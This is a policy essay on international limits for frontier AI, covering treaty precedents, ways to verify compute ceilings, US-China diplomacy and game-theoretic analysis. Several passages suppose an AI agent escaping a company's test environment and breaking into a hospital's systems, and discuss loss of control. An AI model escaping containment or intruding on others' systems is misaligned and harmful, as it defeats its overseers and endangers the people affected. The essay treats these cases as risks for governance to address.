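A limit on frontier AI resembles the Baruch Plan more than it resembles the three successful treaties. Both great powers consider the technology vital, and the country that is ahead would have to trust the one that is behind. Two large differences are that private companies own the leading models and that the American lead is probably months, not years. A short lead makes a bargain more attractive to a country that fears losing its lead, but it also makes any pause seem more dangerous.

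In the four cases, what states had to give up explains the results better than how much they knew. States reached an agreement on Antarctic minerals when they knew almost nothing about them, but failed to reach one on nuclear weapons even though they knew exactly what a bomb could do. Four cases cannot prove a rule, but these give little reason to expect that governments will accept strict limits on AI once the danger is clear.

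### A framework now and protocols later

States can also agree on a framework convention first and add binding limits in later protocols, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Governments began negotiating in 1982 and signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention committed them to cooperate on research and share information but did not limit any chemical.

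Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The negotiators already had a forum and a shared body of research, and in September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In 1990 they agreed to phase out those CFCs.

Several features of the protocol would suit AI:

- Members can tighten an existing limit by a two-thirds majority, and the new limit also binds those that voted against it.
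- They restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which gives those countries a reason to join.
- Developing countries received ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund to help them do so.

An AI convention on this pattern might begin with shared tests and incident reports. A first protocol could cover agents that attack computer systems, and another could limit training if the evidence of danger grew. Governments could start without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

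The same method has worked much less well for the climate. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992, in which rich countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for those countries but did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1992.

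A few companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, whereas every economy used fossil fuels. The parties to the climate convention also never agreed on a majority voting rule, so they decide by consensus. Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers, but like fossil fuels, it has great economic value and no easy substitute. A framework convention on AI would therefore need majority voting from the start, as in the Montreal Protocol, because members that expected to lose from stricter limits would be unlikely to accept it later.

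Finke also argues that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, which gave governments time to do research before they limited anything, while AI is advancing fast and exponentially. He therefore proposes that states limit training compute at once and decide later when to relax the limit. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A state could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a non-member catching up.

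This would protect people during the years of research, but governments would have to accept the hardest part first. Finke also sees a weakness in any fixed end date, because developers who expect the limit to lapse can use the wait to prepare for a surge.

A less demanding agreement would impose strict limits only if certain events occurred later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear sign that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A convention could require testing now and impose a ceiling on training once that sign appeared. Governments that doubt this will happen soon would give up little by signing, and those that fear it would have a rule ready. The parties would need a measure that outsiders could check, because a company could otherwise avoid the ceiling by reporting a figure just below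 half.

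## Could compliance with an agreement be checked?

Governments could already check parts of an agreement on large training runs, using sales records, satellites, inspectors and informants. To be confident that a determined rival was not cheating, they would also need devices that nobody has finished building. These checks would mostly miss small training runs, the everyday use of models and research ideas.

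### What each side would need to know

Suppose the United States and China agree that no developer may train a model above a set limit without a safety test. Each government declares its large data centres and what they are computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task of checking these declarations into four questions:

- Did the declared data centres really do the work that their owners reported?
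- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did the same data centres also do work that their owners left out?
- Does the country have data centres that it never declared?

A party can cheat by avoiding detection on just one of these questions, so a set of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. The checks must also protect secrets, because no developer wants a rival's inspectors to read its training code or copy its models.

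The ratings in this table are rough judgements that draw mainly on the technical surveys.

| Method | What it could detect | How ready it is | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chips that go missing after leaving the factory | Usable now for new chips, patchy for old ones | Customers and quantities |
| Satellites and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Location and size |
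| On-site inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | Usable now, but needs many inspectors | Layout and equipment |
| Location checks built into chips | Chips that someone has moved abroad | Early versions exist | Approximate location |
| Activity logs built into chips | Forbidden training | Not yet secure against a hostile state | Little if the encryption holds, the model itself if it fails |
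| Outside checks on computation | False or incomplete declarations | Mostly designs | Little, if both sides trust the equipment |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now, reliability unclear | Whatever the person discloses |

### Following the chips

New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies in their markets and that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factories and record each one's serial number, buyer and destination.

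Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the remaining owners and reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips to about a million, which is still far more than a forbidden training run would need.

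*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks on export documents as low in effectiveness because sellers can forge paperwork and chips often pass through small resellers in several countries.

### Finding data centres from outside

Large data centres can be identified from space mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which look unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips has coolers like those of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none below that.

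The size of a site also determines how quickly it can train a model. The times below use the chip speed assumed in the MIRI draft treaty.

| Cluster | Can a satellite pick it out? | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100 chips | Usually | 12 days |
| 1,000 H100 chips | Rarely | 4 months |
| 100 H100 chips | No | More than 3 years |

Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use nearly as much power at night as by day. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and a government hiding a site could refuse to hand over the records.

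This assumes that nobody has disguised the building. A state might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips in an underground data centre, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites than the public research suggests.

### Sending inspectors

Inspectors could start work almost immediately with existing technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research. They would count chips, compare serial numbers with sales records, look for tampering and install cameras.

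An American criminal case shows how a host might fool inspectors. In a 2026 indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme replaced the missing machines with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

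Inspectors can make this harder by switching the machines on and reading the chips' IDs electronically. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. An owner who had sent them to another country would struggle to get them back in time.

### Checks built into the chips

Advanced chips contain a secret key that they can use to prove their identity. A server at a known location can send a chip a message and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must come from within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost 2.5 to 12.5 million dollars a year, a small sum for a leading chipmaker. But an owner can distort the timing by rerouting the signals,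 and anyone who extracted the key could reply from elsewhere. The method also doesn't work while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse.

American export controls may soon provide a large trial of location checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling to China, would require them on exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that the semiconductor industry's association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation. Congress had yet to pass it.

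Chips could in principle also sign a record of everything they compute. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand a hostile state, because individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar features made by leading companies. Replacing 4 million chips at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars. Chips could also be designed to block forbidden work rather than just record it, but whoever controlled the blocking might misuse it to disable a rival's computers.

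### Checking what a cluster computed

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them purely for security and add them to existing data centres.

One way to check a developer's declaration about a training run is to repeat part of the run. The developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training, and inspectors choose some intervals at random and rerun them on another cluster. If the results don't match, the declaration is false. To protect the model, that cluster would report little more than a pass or a fail. Both governments would have to trust the cluster's hardware, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) call "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

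Inspectors can also compare the work declared for a cluster with the work it could have done. Suppose a site has 20,000 H100 chips, which gives 1.8 million chip-days in 90 days. If inspectors can use power meters and other sensors to account for 95 per cent of those chip-days, the remaining 90,000 are enough for about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly eight times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run. A small measurement error at a large site can therefore hide a serious violation of a low limit.

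*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would record fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from data, for everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors would keep only these codes, which do not reveal the data. They could later demand the data behind any code, and a secure facility would check whether it matched the code and the declared work. If a developer had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre unnoticed, but it would not prevent the work itself.

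*Verification for International AI Governance*, a paper by Oxford researchers, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That depends on someone funding the work well before it is needed for a treaty.

### People who know

Training a leading model takes many people, and any of them might report a violation. Baker and colleagues found that OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in private, so that talking to an inspector would not by itself mark someone as an informant. Inspectors could also limit their questions to compliance, which would protect most trade secrets.

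Governments can also pay for information. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

It is hard to know how well this would work against a state that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely. The team could also become smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering.

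### How better methods erode a fixed limit

At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that the MIRI draft assumes, a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need far fewer in three years:

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³

A ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would no longer prevent a training run once it needed less computation than that. A cluster of 100 H100 chips, too small to identify by satellite, would need more than three years for the run today but could then finish it in about six weeks.

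*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. If a capability takes 10²⁵ operations now, in three years it would take 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the slow end of that range and 6.8 × 10²² at the fast end, a 25-fold difference. These estimates are for general language performance, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall faster or more slowly.

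Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would have more places to check each time. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. Verification could give governments time to study the newest models and prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap.

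### Use, scattered training and ideas

A model is much easier to hide after training, because its owner can copy it to another site and run it on far fewer chips than it took to make. Inspectors could test a public chatbot, but they would learn nothing about a copy that an intelligence agency used in secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's parameters inside a few closely guarded data centres and monitoring those centres, though this is impossible for models that anyone can already download.

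A developer could also split one training run among many sites. This is less convenient than using one large data centre, but a treaty that put inspectors in large data centres would make it attractive. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. They also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, the chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with one another, but the group could send out only enough data to answer users' questions, which is too little to take part in training elsewhere.

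Research ideas are even harder to monitor, because a better training method needs no factory and can fit in a short document. Inspectors would have to learn of it almost entirely from people.

### Lessons from weapons inspection

Nuclear arms control offers the best precedents. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors worked beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, watching every departing truck for banned missiles. Inspectors could monitor shipments from a chip factory in much the same way.

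The IAEA's experience in Iraq is less encouraging, because its inspectors concentrated on facilities that Iraq had declared and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country. It also takes environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material, but this method would not work for chips because they leave no such traces.

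Chemical inspectors have more experience with commercial secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention they visit ordinary companies, which may shield sensitive equipment from view if they can show their compliance another way. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, but this did not cover undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it had declared, yet the treaty's investigators concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017.

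The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and compliance would be hard to check even with them, because a laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with much of the same equipment. Large AI training runs are more like nuclear work, since they need big facilities and rely on few suppliers, while small models and research ideas are more like biology. If AI needs less and less compute, checking it will become more like checking biological work.

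The parties would also have to choose who inspects. An international agency might seem more impartial than bilateral oversight, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence services. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, recommends starting with bilateral oversight while preparing international institutions.

### Is partial detection enough?

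Sceptics can argue that inspectors would see only the sites a government chose to declare, and miss the hidden cluster or copied model that could do the most damage. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections revealing enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to help an enemy. For AI, inspections could expose the location of vital data centres or the contents of a leading model.

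Supporters reply that checks need not be perfect, because a large violation takes months and involves many people, chips and suppliers. Suppose three independent methods each have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a violation in any month. Over six months the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent

A government might well decide that the risk was not worth taking, especially if exposure led to sanctions or freed its rivals to abandon the limit too. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald argue that checks on smuggling are useful even if people can evade them, as long as evasion becomes expensive.

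The reply is convincing for large training runs today, but it weakens as they become cheaper. If the same violation takes only six weeks, the chance of exposure falls to about 38 per cent. The acceptable risk also depends on the agreement. Governments could discover a violation of a safety-testing treaty late and still respond, but a 15 per cent chance of missing the one violation that mattered might be too high for a ban on superintelligence.

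## Would the United States and China accept binding limits?

Neither government has offered to accept a binding limit on how capable its AI systems may become. In the autumn of 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other about serious incidents, and their presidents reached an unwritten understanding on military AI. They could plausibly make a binding agreement on one of those narrow subjects. A binding limit on training is much less likely, unless both governments come to fear the AI race itself or become more confident that they could detect cheating by the other.

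### The American position

The UN Security Council has debated AI several times since 2023. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Council on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". His government had already voted against the UN's scientific panel, and at home it prefers voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord.

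Trump's tone changed somewhat after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. He announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on super intelligence (SI), his name for AI, because it "may be too super". He didn't explain what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

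Even a US president who wanted a treaty might not get one, because the Constitution requires approval from two-thirds of the senators who vote, or 67 if all 100 do. A president can make some binding agreements without the Senate, but a successor can usually abandon those more easily than treaties.

### The Chinese position

Chinese officials speak much more warmly of international rules. When the Security Council first debated AI in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called the technology a double-edged sword and supported a central coordinating role for the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and his government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan is a non-binding political programme that covers infrastructure, open-source software, standards, help for developing countries, risk assessment and safety testing.

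China repeated its support for the UN in September 2026, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for a fair and reasonable system of global governance, Xinhua reported. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged countries not to form closed blocs or put up ideological barriers in AI, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News.

None of this has required China to give up much. The UN texts it has sponsored or supported provide for no inspections and put access to technology ahead of restraint. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But its narrow definition covers only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they are launched, and few armies would want such weapons.

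China objects strongly to limits that others impose on it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting such centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the new rules violated understandings between the two presidents. But it then extended a suspension of its own export controls on gallium and other minerals, so it was evidently not ready to end the trade truce.

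These controls make a treaty harder to negotiate. They already slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones, so the United States has less reason to accept a limit on both countries. China would probably demand an end to the controls in any deal. Chinese officials who have watched the controls tighten could easily suspect that an American proposal for a training ceiling was another way to keep China behind.

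### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. They resumed talks in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Using this mechanism gives the talks senior leaders and a regular schedule, but it also ties them to tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could interrupt them when they are needed to deal with an incident.

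After the presidents' summit in Washington later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel in almost identical terms, but used different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the American account, the talks would deal with "risks and benefits". Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on which dangers mattered most, and suggested "uncontrollable agents" and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he said in November he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

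EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not said which incidents would justify an alert, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after a warning.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and gets into a Shanghai hospital's computers. The company is likely to know first, so the channel between the two governments is useless unless the company has to tell its own government quickly. An American official must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and to whom. If nobody calls, Chinese investigators will find an intrusion from American IP addresses and may take it for an attack. Even if someone calls, the Chinese official who answers must decide whether to believe it was an accident.

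Experts interviewed by VOA differed on what should trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested any unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning than Chan's but might produce so many alerts that officials stopped taking them seriously. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

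Triolo added that each country first needs rules requiring its companies to report incidents, and that the channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. A useful warning may reveal how an agent escaped a laboratory or which weakness it exploited, and the recipient could exploit the same weakness.

The next round was due by November. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, eight days after the Shenzhen summit. No result appears to have been published by the end of the month.

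### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the clearest account of the understanding on military AI, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This understanding goes further than the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

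The two halves of Bessent's sentence set slightly different limits. A drone that selected and destroyed a single lorry without human approval would breach the first half but perhaps not the second, since destroying one lorry is hardly a major action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

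VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. In China's published account, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it "under human control". An unwritten agreement between states can legally bind them, as Article 3 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognises, but only if they intended it to. Nothing public suggests that Trump and Xi intended this.

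### Why both might race even if both would rather not

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show what would have to change. Suppose each government can either race or restrain its developers, for example by keeping training runs below an agreed ceiling. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and the American result comes first in each pair.

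| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. A treaty alone doesn't help, because each side would still gain by breaking it.

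Now suppose both governments believe there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an AI system if one or both countries race. Each would lose 30 in the disaster, wherever it started. The expected loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3, which is subtracted from each country's payoff in every outcome except the one where both hold back.

| Assurance game | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
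| **United States races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If China shows restraint, the United States now does best to do the same, because 3 is more than 2. But if China races, the United States should still race, since it faces the same danger either way and would fall behind if it didn't. Economists call this an assurance game. Each side prefers restraint if it thinks the other is likely enough to show restraint, which with these numbers means a probability of at least 50 per cent.

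One game changes into the other when the expected loss exceeds 2, so the chance of disaster has to be above 2 ÷ 30, or just under 7 per cent. Both governments have to believe the chance is that high. If American officials put it at 10 per cent and Chinese officials at 5, China would expect to get 3.5 by racing alone and would prefer that to 3. The Americans, knowing this, would race too.

Better detection can have the same effect even if nobody fears a disaster. Return to the prisoner's dilemma, and suppose that a government which catches the other cheating early enough can rejoin the race, leaving both with 1. If the chance of early detection is *q*, cheating on a partner that restrains is worth:

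*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 5 = 5 − 4*q*

That is less than 3 once *q* is above one half. A government that also sees a 5 per cent chance of disaster would need only a one-in-eight chance of early detection to deter it from cheating. Detection also reduces the need for trust. In the assurance game, if each side had an 80 per cent chance of catching the other early, restraint would be worthwhile even for a side that thought the other only about 5 per cent likely to show restraint, because being wrong would do it so little harm.

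Detecting cheating early is the difficult part. If inspectors took six months to expose a secret training run, the country that cheated might already have gained a lead close to the seven months that Finke assumes the United States has now.

The example treats each country as a single person with fixed beliefs, but neither country is like that, and companies within each also compete with one another. Still, the example helps show which statements by officials matter. Trump's remark that AI may be "too super" is slight evidence that he sees a danger in the technology itself. By contrast, Frudd reports that Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Someone who thinks his own country reduces the danger by racing has no reason to subtract anything from the value of racing, so he is still playing the first game.

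### The case that rivalry rules out limits

Both governments treat leadership in AI as a source of military and economic power, so an effective limit would deny them something they badly want. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead". On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its opponents, and waiting for a human's approval would slow it down.

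The gap between the two countries in AI also makes agreement harder. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, argued that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. China would therefore see a freeze now as a defeat, and the United States would see one the same way if China caught up first. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on.

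This argument is strong against a ceiling on training but weaker against agreements that don't restrict the AI race. McGuire himself thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

### The case for narrow limits

An AI agent that nobody controls is of no use to the American or the Chinese military. If one damaged a power grid or set off a false nuclear warning, both countries could suffer, and neither would have gained a lead by letting it happen. Their interests overlap much more on preventing such dangers than on the pace of development.

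The United States and the Soviet Union found a similar overlap during an arms race. In a binding agreement of 1971, they promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. The agreement didn't limit the number of weapons. The following year they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships. Both navies had strong reasons to follow these rules because their own sailors were at risk.

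An AI agreement on this pattern could require each side to report, within a fixed number of hours, any agent that escaped and entered the other's critical systems. If one side broke this promise, the other would often find out, because it would have its own evidence of the intrusion. A promise never to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would be harder to check, but each side has little reason to cheat because neither president is likely to want to give that decision away.

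Bessent made a version of this argument when he said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but he was too optimistic. An army gives up very little by keeping a person in charge of launching a nuclear missile, but it could lose a large battle if a person had to control every drone. The two countries' interests overlap only on a few rare, enormously important decisions.

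Even those decisions need precise rules. Liao warned that without clear limits on what humans must decide, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Giving an officer thirty seconds to approve a list of targets would technically satisfy the Shenzhen understanding.

### Agreeing on terms before red lines

Chinese policy researchers have proposed that the two countries agree on a shared vocabulary of AI risks before they try to negotiate red lines. American and Chinese experts at the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have started this outside government by working on a joint glossary of AI terms.

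The order makes sense because two governments can use the same words for different fears. "Loss of control" might mean an agent that copies itself onto other computers, or software that gives citizens information their government dislikes. Two delegations could sign a ban on "uncontrollable AI" and discover only after an accident that they had meant different things. Defining an incident is also less threatening than limiting a weapon, so officials can do it while they still distrust each other. In VOA's report, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit."

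States could use negotiations over definitions to put off limits indefinitely. The parties to the CCW spent years debating what an autonomous weapon is, and the delay did not hurt the states that opposed a treaty. The United States and China could reduce this problem by defining one term at a time and using each definition immediately. For instance, if they defined "unauthorised access by an autonomous agent", they could begin exchanging alerts about such access the next month, before agreeing on what superintelligence is.

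### What other states could do without the two

A limit on training would achieve little if the United States and China stayed out, because they have most of the computing capacity. But other countries could agree on how AI systems may be sold and used in their territory, and on what to tell one another when something goes wrong.

Other governments' best means of influence is access to their markets. A group of countries larger than the EU could require the tests in the EU's AI Act, and a company would then have more to lose by refusing them. But the US government can also put pressure on other governments. It could again bar foreigners from using the newest American models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. Trump also said in November that he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. If he did, other governments would have fewer data centres that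 their own inspectors could visit.

A few countries, most clearly the Netherlands, control something that both the United States and China need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and in theory it could sell the company's chipmaking machines only to countries that accepted inspections. That would risk a fierce reaction from the United States, which has leverage over ASML because the machines contain American technology. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has said that export controls are a Dutch decision and opposed an American bill to tighten them, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad, which cited the South China Morning Post. He and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, also jointly endorsed multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN.

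Smaller states can also make some conduct harder to defend. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but from 2014 to 2020 its policy followed most of the treaty's rules outside the Korean peninsula. In 2024, however, the United States sent such mines to Ukraine. A treaty against autonomous weapons that target people might have a similar influence, but it would probably be just as easy to set aside in a war.

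A coalition could also write its treaty in two parts. Shared tests and incident reports would begin once, say, ten countries had ratified the treaty. A ceiling on training would take effect only after both the United States and China had joined, so neither would have to limit its training while the other did not. A similar condition has kept the whole nuclear test-ban treaty out of force, but here it would delay only the ceiling. The other members could still run the tests and collect incident reports, for years if necessary.
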